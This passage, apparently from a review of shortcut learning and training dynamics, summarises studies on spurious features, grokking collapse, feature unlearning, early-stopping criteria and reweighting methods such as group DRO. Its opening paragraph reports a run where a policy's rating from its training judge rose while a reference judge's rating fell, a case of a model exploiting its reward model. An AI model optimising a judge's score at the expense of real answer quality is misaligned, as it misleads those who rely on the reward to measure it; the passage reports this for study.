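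Quality can fall when another language model provides the reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a run in which the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while a separate reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the reference judge would choose the later model's answer over the earlier model's only about 15% of the time. The cause is unknown, and the reference judge does not directly measure what people would prefer.

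### Reinforcement learning that reduced reliance on irrelevant details

Longer reinforcement learning can weaken the influence of a misleading cue when following the cue earns no reward. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps, rewarding correct final answers. They tested it on 500 problems, with and without one or two irrelevant numbers added to each. The added numbers lowered accuracy by a relative 39% before training and by around 17% after 2,000 steps. In a second run that started from the base model, the effect rose and fell between checkpoints.

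They also tested whether a wrong answer suggested in the prompt could mislead the model. The table shows the drop in accuracy at four checkpoints as a percentage of the largest possible drop.

| Task | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 13.1 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-digit addition | 7.2 | 9.9 | 58.1 | 20.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 6.3 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
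| Logic (ProofWriter) | 11.2 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning steadily reduces spurious correlations. The results for mathematics problems and two of the logic tasks support this, but the suggested answer had more influence on addition at the end of training than at the start. At step 1,000 its influence was eight times as large as before training. It had fallen by step 2,000, but with only four checkpoints from a single run, it is unclear whether the fall would have continued. The training data were mathematics word problems, so the model had little direct practice at long addition.

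## Networks that find a general solution and later lose it

Some networks learn a general solution and later stop using it, even though their training loss keeps falling or stays close to zero. A shortcut may replace the general solution, but the network may also memorise its training examples or lose the solution in some other way. This pattern alone therefore isn't strong evidence that long training strengthens shortcuts.

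### From examples in the prompt to stored labels

In-context learning is a network's ability to do a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task that allowed this but did not require it. Each input contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights.

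Two tests showed which strategy a network used, because only one strategy could work in each. In the first, the characters had new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each input, so stored labels were useless and guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the second, the prompt had no matching character whose label the network could copy.

Copying appeared first. Its accuracy peaked and then gradually declined, while the networks slowly came to use stored labels more and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, but most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. The decline did not show up in accuracy on the training task, which was 100% with either strategy.

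Deeper networks lost the ability to copy labels about as fast as shallower ones. Wider networks and networks with more characters to learn lost it more slowly. A moderate penalty on squared weights stopped the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks, which suggests that copying labels needs smaller weights than storing them does.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a smaller version of the task, using a two-layer transformer, 12,800 characters and two labelled images per prompt. By the end of training, the network used a hybrid strategy in which it had stored a label for each character but could output that label only if it also appeared in the prompt. It scored 98.7% when the right label was paired with the wrong character, and barely beat chance when the right label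 was missing.

The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. At first, this layer passed information about each image to the label after it, and the second layer used that information to find the label of the matching image and copy it to the output. Later, the first layer mostly processed each label on its own, so the second layer found the right label by its identity. When Singh and colleagues combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the network behaved much as it had at those checkpoints, except for those from the very start of training.

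The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second. This sharing helps explain why copying appears at all. On data that only copying could solve, a network trained from scratch made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a fully trained network.

A toy model shows why copying later fades. Its loss has the form

(A + μ)B + αC

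where A is the error of the copying strategy, B is the error of the hybrid strategy, and C is large when both strategies are strong in the first layer. The constant μ is an error that copying cannot remove. If μ is zero, perfecting either strategy brings the loss to zero, so the faster one wins. If μ is positive, only the hybrid can do so, and it eventually replaces copying.

In the original data, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character, so the match was imperfect. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted, and it also persisted in the larger networks from the 2023 experiments. This is good evidence that copying had faded because it could not quite reach the lowest loss.

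Transformers can also switch from a stored solution to using the prompt. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict a point on a sine wave from ten other points in the prompt. The wave changed gradually during training. The networks first relied on a curve stored in their weights and only later learned to use the prompt. On a task with handwritten characters, they first used the prompt and then relied increasingly on stored labels.

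Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how hard each strategy is to learn, which they measured as the total loss during training on data that strongly favoured it. Storing 1,623 labels is much harder than storing one curve. To test this explanation, they made the labels easier to store by cutting the number of characters to 100. This reversed the order, and the networks started with stored labels and later switched to the prompt.

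Stored labels count as a spurious feature if the network will later have to handle new labels. A character's identity always predicts its label in training (p is zero) but predicts nothing once the labels change. This feature is not *simple*, though, because storing thousands of labels is harder than finding a match. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly describes the general solution as roughly a simplified version of the memorised one, learned on the way to memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the switch as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. In these experiments, late training replaced a simple general strategy with a complex specific one, which is the reverse of a simple shortcut taking over.

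### Word identity in language models

The best evidence that networks can lose a general solution to a simple shortcut comes from language models. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell nouns from adjectives at successive checkpoints of BERT-style models. They tested the probes on sentences such as "The dog is happy", where a word's identity and its position each show whether it is a noun or an adjective.

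With the noun and the adjective replaced by random vectors, the probes could rely only on position. They did well on these sentences early in training but fell to chance by the end. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", where position and word identity conflict, the probes increasingly followed word identity.

Word identity fits the definition of a shortcut because it usually predicts a word's part of speech but fails in phrases like "the main green", where "green" is a noun. It is also a simple feature, since a probe can read it from the word's vector before any layer has processed the sentence.

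Anand and colleagues found a similar loss in small models trained on an artificial language. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, so a model that relied only on a word's identity could reach at most 95% accuracy. The models learned early to handle unseen words, then lost that ability. Most of them still made some use of position for familiar words, so the shortcut of relying on identity did not take over completely. Repeatedly resetting the word vectors during training preserved the ability to handle unseen words, but a penalty on the weights did not.

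The evidence from the BERT-style models is less direct because it depends on what the probes learned. The probes were fitted to ordinary sentences, in which identity and position usually agree, so a probe could come to favour identity because identity had become easier to read, even if the model still represented position.

### Collapse after grokking

Grokking, the long delay between perfect training accuracy and high test accuracy, is often a reason to keep training. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, found that test accuracy can fall again if training continues long enough.

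In one experiment, researchers trained a network with three layers of weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. At 200 images per step, training used each image two million times. Test accuracy rose sharply after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around one million. Without weight decay, test accuracy then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak.

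In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the digit experiment with smaller starting weights and trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. The table gives average test accuracy in each period of training.

| Task | Before the rise | Around the peak | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller starting weights | 49% | 89% | 62% |
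| Addition modulo 113 | 40% | 97% | 68% |

The networks lost only part of what they had learned, although the abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the digits and less than 1% on the addition task, and the networks still scored above those levels.

### Correlation traps and digit shapes

Prakash and Martin propose a "correlation trap" as their main warning sign, which they detect without training or test data. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix W, then calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the shuffled matrix. These measure how strongly the shuffled matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Theory predicts an upper limit on these eigenvalues for a matrix of ordinary random numbers, and a trap is an eigenvalue far above that limit. Since shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, a trap points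 to a few abnormally large weights.

One such weight can be enough to create a trap. In the first layer of the digit network, which has 200 × 784 weights, their theorem implies that a weight more than about 42 times the standard deviation of the others would do this. After the collapse, the largest weight in this layer by magnitude was about −14.8, far outside the earlier range.

Traps became much more common as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps without weight decay and 2 with it. Accuracy had barely dropped in the network with weight decay, so a trap does not always mean a collapse. The two papers differ on when traps appeared. Without weight decay, the 2025 counts show one trap in each of the first two layers at peak accuracy, while the 2026 counts show none.

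Prakash and Martin also plotted the input pattern to which the first layer responded most strongly. It looked like noise before grokking, like a smooth ring at peak accuracy and like the digit 8 after the collapse. Individual units also came to resemble digits. Prakash and Martin plausibly interpret these shapes as memorised training examples, but a shape resembling an 8 could also be an average of many 8s. Comparing the shapes with individual training images would help distinguish these explanations.

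A shortcut probably doesn't explain the fall on the digit task. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a pattern that predicts the label in one set should also predict it in the other. Memorisation is a better explanation, although the optimiser may also have contributed. Prakash and Martin used AdamW, which can take fairly large steps even when the gradients are almost zero, and without weight decay nothing shrinks the weights again. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would show how much the optimiser contributed.

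In the addition task, the network seems to have kept the rule but corrupted its representation of numbers. It represented them partly as waves with three main frequencies, which accounted for about 28% of the energy in the number vectors before grokking, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse. Even then, the right answer had the highest score on average over all the sums. The general solution had probably become too noisy to work reliably. A noisy general solution is not a shortcut, nor is it clear evidence that the network memorised examples.

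### Feature unlearning through overfitting

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a different way that networks with two layers of weights can lose a general solution. The target depends on a single direction in the input, plus random noise. To predict it well, the network needs the first-layer weights of its hidden units to align with that direction. The second layer then combines the units' outputs.

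Training on a fixed set of examples has three stages when the network has m hidden units, with m large:

- In a time that does not depend on m, the first layer learns the direction, and training and test error fall together.
- The second-layer weights then grow slowly while the test error stays roughly level.
- At a time proportional to m, the network starts to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, and test error rises to that of a method with fixed features that do not depend on the data.

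Montanari and Urbani call the last stage feature unlearning. It requires noisy labels and enough weights to fit them. The second-layer weights must also start small, because a network with large starting weights can fit the data without first learning the direction. Doubling the number of hidden units roughly doubles the time before overfitting begins. Most of these results rest on an approximation from statistical physics, though simulations of actual networks agree well with it.

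This is memorisation, since the network loses the direction while fitting noise in individual labels. The network has no shortcut to learn, because the inputs contain no second feature that predicts the label in training but fails later.

### Feature unlearning without overfitting

Hidden units can lose their alignment even when there is no fixed training set to memorise. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026), a similar network receives new examples at every step. All its second-layer weights start at the same positive value. In the limit of a very wide network, two numbers describe the whole run: the alignment R between each hidden unit and the right direction, and the second-layer weight a. They change according to

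dR/dτ = ½a(1 − R²)(2S′(R) − aT′(R))

da/dτ = S(R) − aT(R)

where τ is training time, S(R) measures how well the hidden units' output matches the target, T(R) measures how large that output is, and a prime marks a slope. Both equations lower the same test loss, which is a constant minus aS(R) plus ½a²T(R).

The alignment starts at zero, where S and T are also zero, so at first only R changes. R soon reaches a value that makes the bracket in the first equation zero. From then on, a changes slowly and R adjusts to it.

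Suppose the target is z − (z² − 1), where z is the input's position along the right direction, and each hidden unit applies the function t + (t² − 1) to its own input t. Then S(R) = R − 2R² and T(R) = R² + 2R⁴. If a starts at 1 and changes slowly enough, the equations give these values, leaving out the noise in the labels:

| Stage | Alignment R | Second-layer weight a | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
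| Start | 0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| After the fast phase | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| Slow phase | 0.10 | 5.8 | 1.21 |
| Slow phase | 0.05 | 15.8 | 1.10 |
| Slow phase | 0.01 | 96.0 | 1.02 |

The alignment R almost disappears while the test loss keeps improving, because the hidden units produce a quadratic term with the wrong sign. The linear part of the network's output is proportional to aR and the quadratic part to aR², so raising a and lowering R can keep the useful linear part while shrinking the harmful quadratic part. In this example, R eventually falls with time τ as τ^(−1/3), so each halving takes about eight times as long as the one before.

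Imai and colleagues proved that the alignment fades under more general conditions. They write the target and the hidden units' function as sums of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms, and assume that the two linear terms have the same sign. Let k₁ be the order of the lowest nonlinear term in the hidden units' function, and k₀ the order of the lowest nonlinear term that it shares with the target. The alignment can fade in two cases:

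- k₀ + 1 is greater than 2k₁, for example when the hidden units have a quadratic term but the lowest nonlinear term they share with the target is of order four.
- k₀ + 1 is less than 2k₁, and the shared terms have opposite signs, as in the example above.

The starting value of a must also lie in a range from which a keeps growing. In the example, every positive starting value does. For other targets, the equations imply that a small enough starting value can lead to lasting alignment instead. The proof assumes that a changes much more slowly than R. In simulations of ordinary networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units, the alignment also decayed gradually, though with visible random fluctuations.

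This kind of unlearning differs from both memorisation and reliance on a shortcut, because the output still depends on the right direction. This happens because the weak alignments of many hidden units add up while their other responses cancel out. The output becomes a simpler function of the right direction, somewhat as the ResNet-50's most important features became simpler during training. But the remaining linear term is part of the true target, so a network can become simpler late in training without becoming more dependent on anything spurious.

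## Deciding when to stop training

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the end of a run. Developers usually set aside a random part of the training data as a validation set and measure average accuracy or loss on it after every epoch. They end the run when the score has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, and keep the checkpoint with the best score.

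Stopping when average validation accuracy peaks works well if the model will later face data like the training data. But a validation set drawn at random from the training data has the same share p of minority examples, for which the shortcut fails, so the shortcut works equally well there. If a network classifies a share A of majority examples and a share B of minority examples correctly, its average validation accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB. At p = 0.05, a drop of 20 percentage points in minority accuracy lowers the average by one point, and a gain of just over one point in majority accuracy cancels this out. At p = 0, the validation set has no minority examples, so a network that uses only the background can score as well as one that recognises the bird.

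### Three checkpoints

Suppose a validation set has 1,900 majority and 100 minority photographs, and a run produces these three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 94% | 70% | 92.8% |
| Epoch 20 | 96% | 78% | 95.1% |
| Epoch 80 | 98% | 55% | 95.9% |

Of the checkpoints at epochs 5, 20 and 80, average accuracy is highest at epoch 80 and worst-group accuracy is highest at epoch 20. Between epochs 20 and 80, the network gets 38 more majority photographs right and 23 fewer minority ones, so its average rises even though it becomes much worse on the minority. Stopping as early as possible would also be a mistake, because the network is less accurate on both groups at epoch 5 than at epoch 20.

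Worst-group accuracy is the noisier measure, with a standard error of 4 to 5 points, because there are only 100 minority photographs. The 23-point drop is therefore probably real, but the 8-point advantage of epoch 20 over epoch 5 could be partly chance.

### Short runs and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues tested short runs with standard training and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, so it needs a group label for every training example.

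Always training on the worst group alone would be unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight that changes gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network using the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

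Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. After ten examples from each group, the weights are 0.13 and 0.87. The weights would stop shifting if the two losses became equal.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The image networks trained for one epoch in the short runs, and for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA in the long runs. BERT trained on MultiNLI for 3 epochs in the short run and 20 in the long run. The strong penalty on squared weights was 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA.

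| Dataset | Training | Standard | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Long run | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Short run | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Long run | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Short run | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Long run | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Short run | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, short runs and strong penalties lowered worst-group accuracy under standard training but raised it under group DRO. Once a network fits every training example, its loss is near zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to correct. After a long run on CelebA, the group DRO network correctly classified all of the worst group's training examples but only 41.1% of its test examples.

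When a network can't fit every training example, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. After one epoch on Waterbirds (only 38 updates), training accuracy on the worst group was 7.1% with standard training and 74.2% with group DRO. Group DRO lowered average test accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.8 points across the three datasets.

Small groups also tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. With group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. When C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

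Choosing the best epoch barely improved the worst-group accuracy of standard training. Sagawa and colleagues searched over epochs and penalty strengths and kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Standard training then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, only slightly above its results after long runs. The same search with group DRO, adjusted for group size on the image datasets, reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%.

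### The best epoch depends on the training method

Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size and got much better results from standard training. The table shows the epoch at which each method, with its best settings, reached its highest worst-group validation accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Waterbirds (of 360) | CelebA (of 60) | CivilComments (of 7) | MultiNLI (of 7) |
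|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 257 | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Class upsampling | 109 | 19 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Group upsampling | 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 6 | 15 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

On the image datasets, standard training did best late in the run, while the two methods that give the minority extra weight did best early. This fits LaBonte and colleagues' finding that worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA under upsampling. Idrissi and colleagues also note that a short run with group upsampling resembles subsetting, because the network has probably seen every minority example but only some majority examples.

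These epochs represent different amounts of training because each method used its own learning rate and batch size. The best epoch can also vary greatly. Across the five best settings for group upsampling on Waterbirds, it averaged 89, with a standard deviation of 101.

### Ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data

Developers who don't know which shortcut to look for might still have test data from another source. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and three other datasets with the same ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are attempts to recreate the original test set, while CINIC-10 uses images from ImageNet.

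| Test set | Best epoch in one run | Average accuracy at epoch 50 | Average accuracy at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 120 | 70% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 84 | 68% | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 57 | 57% | 57% |

The best epoch came earlier on the test sets where accuracy was lower. Şimşek and colleagues conclude that this challenges the practice of choosing a stopping point by ordinary test accuracy. But the choice made little difference here, because average accuracy over ten runs changed by a point or less between epochs 50 and 100 and did not fall on any of the four test sets. The four best epochs also come from a single run, and when accuracy is nearly flat, small random fluctuations can move the best epoch by dozens of epochs.

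In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give much broader evidence for continuing to train. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of shift, the points lay close to a straight line. When they tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.2 after every epoch, the networks stayed on the same line throughout training, with an R² of 0.99. Training length also did not change the line for CINIC-10, images with added fog, rendered objects under different lighting, or satellite images from later years.

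Stopping early therefore moved a model along the line but not above it. For shifts like these, the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy should also be close to the best on shifted data. The best epochs can still differ, as they did in the CIFAR-10 run, because a close fit over a wide range of accuracies allows differences of half a point near the end of training.

The pattern is a less reliable guide when a network depends on a shortcut, because most of these shifts do not specifically break a feature that predicted the label in training. Miller and colleagues found one exception to the pattern when they tested models on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new ones. The slides differed mainly in staining and imaging, so some models may have relied on these hospital-specific cues more than others.

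With group DRO on CelebA, the longer training run had higher average accuracy than the shorter one (94.7% against 91.8%), but its worst-group accuracy was 47 points lower.

### Choosing with group labels

The most direct criterion is worst-group accuracy on validation data, but it requires developers to know the shortcut in advance and label it in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 17.2 for group upsampling and 14.9 for group DRO. These losses come from choosing worse settings as well as worse epochs.

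Methods that train without group labels often still depend on them to decide when to stop. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods and selects the checkpoint for all of them by worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but a user without group labels might get much worse results from the same methods.

The labels are also of limited use if the rarest group is small. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land because its makers balanced the backgrounds within each class. With the training proportions, it would have about 14, and at 85% accuracy on that group, the standard error would rise from about 3 percentage points to almost 10, more than the difference between many checkpoints. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

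Recent experiments support this warning, although they concern choices other than when to stop. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that tuning for worst-group loss on synthetic data worked with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could leave the worst group worse off than tuning for total loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a correction method that developers can apply at different layers of a network. On CelebA, applying it at layer 1 gave the highest average accuracy over the groups in validation, but layer 6 gave the highest in testing.

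### Choosing without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared stopping rules that use only class labels. They applied each rule to the validation scores from many training runs and compared the chosen checkpoint with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost on three of the six main datasets and on average over all six. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

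| Stopping rule | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on the class it handles worst. It looks like an excellent substitute, but of the datasets it was tested on, Yang and colleagues list only CelebA and MetaShift as having spurious correlations. On MetaShift, it was hardly better than overall accuracy. Its greatest advantage was on CheXpert, where one class is rare and overall accuracy can favour a model that neglects it.

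Group sizes explain why checking class accuracy helps on CelebA. Blond men make up 5.7% of blond faces but only 0.9% of all faces, so a drop in accuracy on them lowers accuracy on the blond class more than six times as much as it lowers the overall average. In Waterbirds, the exceptions make up 5% of each class in the training data, so on validation data with the same mix, a drop in accuracy on them would lower class accuracy no more than the average.

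*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing. That metric is a sensible default if the suspected minority group belongs to a rare class.

Even ordinary checkpoint selection may bring little benefit over keeping the last checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests several selection rules on language models, in experiments that do not involve shortcuts. Two rules based on generated answers beat validation-loss selection by 0.71 and 0.85 percentage points, but it was unclear whether they beat the final checkpoint. In a second experiment, increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions improved one rule's choices by 0.87 points and another's by 0.27, but it was again unclear whether they beat the final checkpoint.

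### Warning signs in the weights

Other criteria need no validation data. Truong and Truong suggest tracking the norm of the weights. They take continued growth as a sign that the network is keeping the shortcut, and a peak followed by a decline as a sign that it is moving to the core feature. They consider the final layer the more sensitive guide. On CIFAR-10 with coloured borders, its squared norm fell by 45% from its peak, compared with 31% for the first layer.

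This sign would have misled developers on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was highest in the runs whose norm kept growing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was about equally poor whether the norm grew or shrank.

Prakash and Martin examine the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. Besides looking for the correlation traps described earlier, they fit the tail of the eigenvalue distribution to x^(−α). A smaller α means the tail falls off more slowly, so there are more very large eigenvalues. Their theory links α = 2 to the best generalisation and lower values to overfitting.

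In Prakash and Martin's digit network without weight decay, the average α was 4.0 before test accuracy rose, 2.9 around its peak and 1.1 after the collapse. It fell below 2 just after accuracy had dropped, too late to serve as a warning. In the addition task, α rose after the collapse. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in two large language models released by OpenAI, but did not show that these layers caused any failures. They have not tested their measures on benchmarks with shortcuts. Martin also wrote the software that calculates these measures.

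Weights alone cannot show that a feature is spurious, because a network that relies on the background could be accurate in one setting and fail in another with the same weights. The weight spectrum might reveal memorisation, but not reliance on a spurious feature.

| Criterion | What it needs | Evidence for its use with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels and enough validation examples from the rarest group | Strong on the four benchmarks, but noisy for tiny groups |
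| Worst-class accuracy | Class labels | Good on CelebA, with little advantage on MetaShift |
| Average accuracy | Class labels | Often selects a checkpoint that is poor on the minority |
| Weight norms | Weights from several checkpoints | Mixed on CIFAR-10, with no benefit on Waterbirds or CelebA |
| Weight spectra | Weights only | None on the shortcut benchmarks |

### Core features that arrive late

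Early stopping does the most harm when a network learns the shortcut quickly and the core feature slowly. While the network uses only the shortcut, its average validation accuracy may barely change for a long time, so training can look finished before the network has learned the core feature.

Rarer exceptions make this mistake more likely. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation, the core feature took almost five times as long to overtake the shortcut at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.1. Average accuracy also has less room to improve, at most one percentage point instead of ten. A patience rule could easily end the run before the core feature overtakes the shortcut.

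In Tu and colleagues' MultiNLI experiments, early stopping with a patience of three epochs would have ended BERT's training at about epoch 8 and kept the checkpoint from epoch 5. Developers would have missed about five more epochs of improvement on exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut.

Instead of deciding in advance when to stop, developers can complete a long run, save checkpoints along the way and choose among them afterwards. This takes more computing time and storage but keeps both early and late solutions available. The choice of checkpoint matters less if they plan to retrain the final layer on group-balanced data, since Izmailov and colleagues found that features from the end of a run were usually about as good as those from the best early checkpoint.

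## Choosing the order and weighting of training data

A stopping rule only lets developers choose among the checkpoints that a run produces. They can also alter the run itself by changing which examples the network trains on, when it trains on them and how much weight each one gets.

### Starting with a balanced set

Deng and colleagues, whose theory describes how a shortcut can take over early in training, designed a method to prevent the takeover. They call it progressive data expansion:

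1. Draw equally many training examples from every group, as many as the smallest group contains. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 56 = 224 images.
2. Train on this balanced set for a fixed number of epochs.
3. Add a few more examples, drawn as evenly as possible from the groups, and train a little longer. Repeat this step.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

In the balanced set, the shortcut disagrees with the label as often as it agrees, so the training updates that strengthen reliance on the shortcut cancel out those that weaken it. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

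| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | After the balanced start | After adding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 45.0% | 86.3% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.2% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain came from the balanced start. Adding data contributed another three to four points.

Deng and colleagues think momentum keeps the network relying on the core feature once the data become unbalanced. With momentum, each update includes a running average of earlier gradients, which still point towards the core feature. The evidence for this is mixed. On synthetic data with p = 0.02, erasing the momentum after the balanced start lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.5%, whereas adding all the remaining data at once lowered it to 74.2%. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy fell quickly after they reset the optimiser.

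A simpler explanation is that the network hardly trained on unbalanced data. On Waterbirds, the best checkpoint came after the equivalent of 8.9 passes over the full training set, or about 43,000 image presentations. The best version of the method added ten images at a time. With at least one pass over the current set between additions, 43,000 presentations allow about 70 additions, so the network had seen at most about 950 of the 4,795 images. If the draws were even, p would still have been about 0.25 at that point, compared with 0.05 in the full data. After the balanced start, the learning rate was also only a hundredth of the original. Keeping the original rate reduced worst-group accuracy to 85.4%.

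The two-input linear classifier can be used to roughly estimate how long a good start can last, because its equations still apply when p changes during training. Suppose the classifier trains on one mix of examples until t = 147 and then switches to data with p = 0.05. The table gives the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight.

| First mix | At the switch | 100 units of time later | 10,000 units later |
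|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups (p = 0.5) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Same mix throughout (p = 0.05) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Majority only (p = 0) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

After a start on balanced data, longer training on skewed data strengthens the shortcut for a while, even relative to the core feature. The advantage of the balanced start eventually almost disappears. A deep network might keep more of this advantage, since its early training also shapes the features that later layers build on.

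The method requires a group label for every training example. It also adds several settings to tune, including how long to run the balanced phase and how many examples to add at a time.

*Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu and Gurevych, 2024) provides broader evidence that brief early interventions can matter. Liu and Gurevych varied which weights were trained and left the data unchanged. They first trained only the top block of a network, then made another block trainable every k steps. For image networks trained from scratch, the best choice of k raised accuracy on corrupted images by 30.6 percentage points for handwritten digits, but by only 3.3 and 1.8 points for two collections of small photographs. Fine-tuning a pretrained image transformer this way raised accuracy on new styles of image by 2.7 and 4.3 points. Waiting too long between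 blocks lowered ordinary accuracy.

These are the largest gains over many values of k, so a developer without shifted test data to choose k with might gain less. Liu and Gurevych also distinguish the shifts they study, such as added noise or a new language, from shifts that break a spurious correlation. Their results support the view that early training matters, but not any particular way of removing a shortcut.

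### Learning from the mistakes of a short run

Developers often have no group labels for their training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first network's mistakes instead. The method trains this network briefly in the standard way and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a final network on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times.

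On average across the four benchmarks, Just Train Twice (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over standard training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO.

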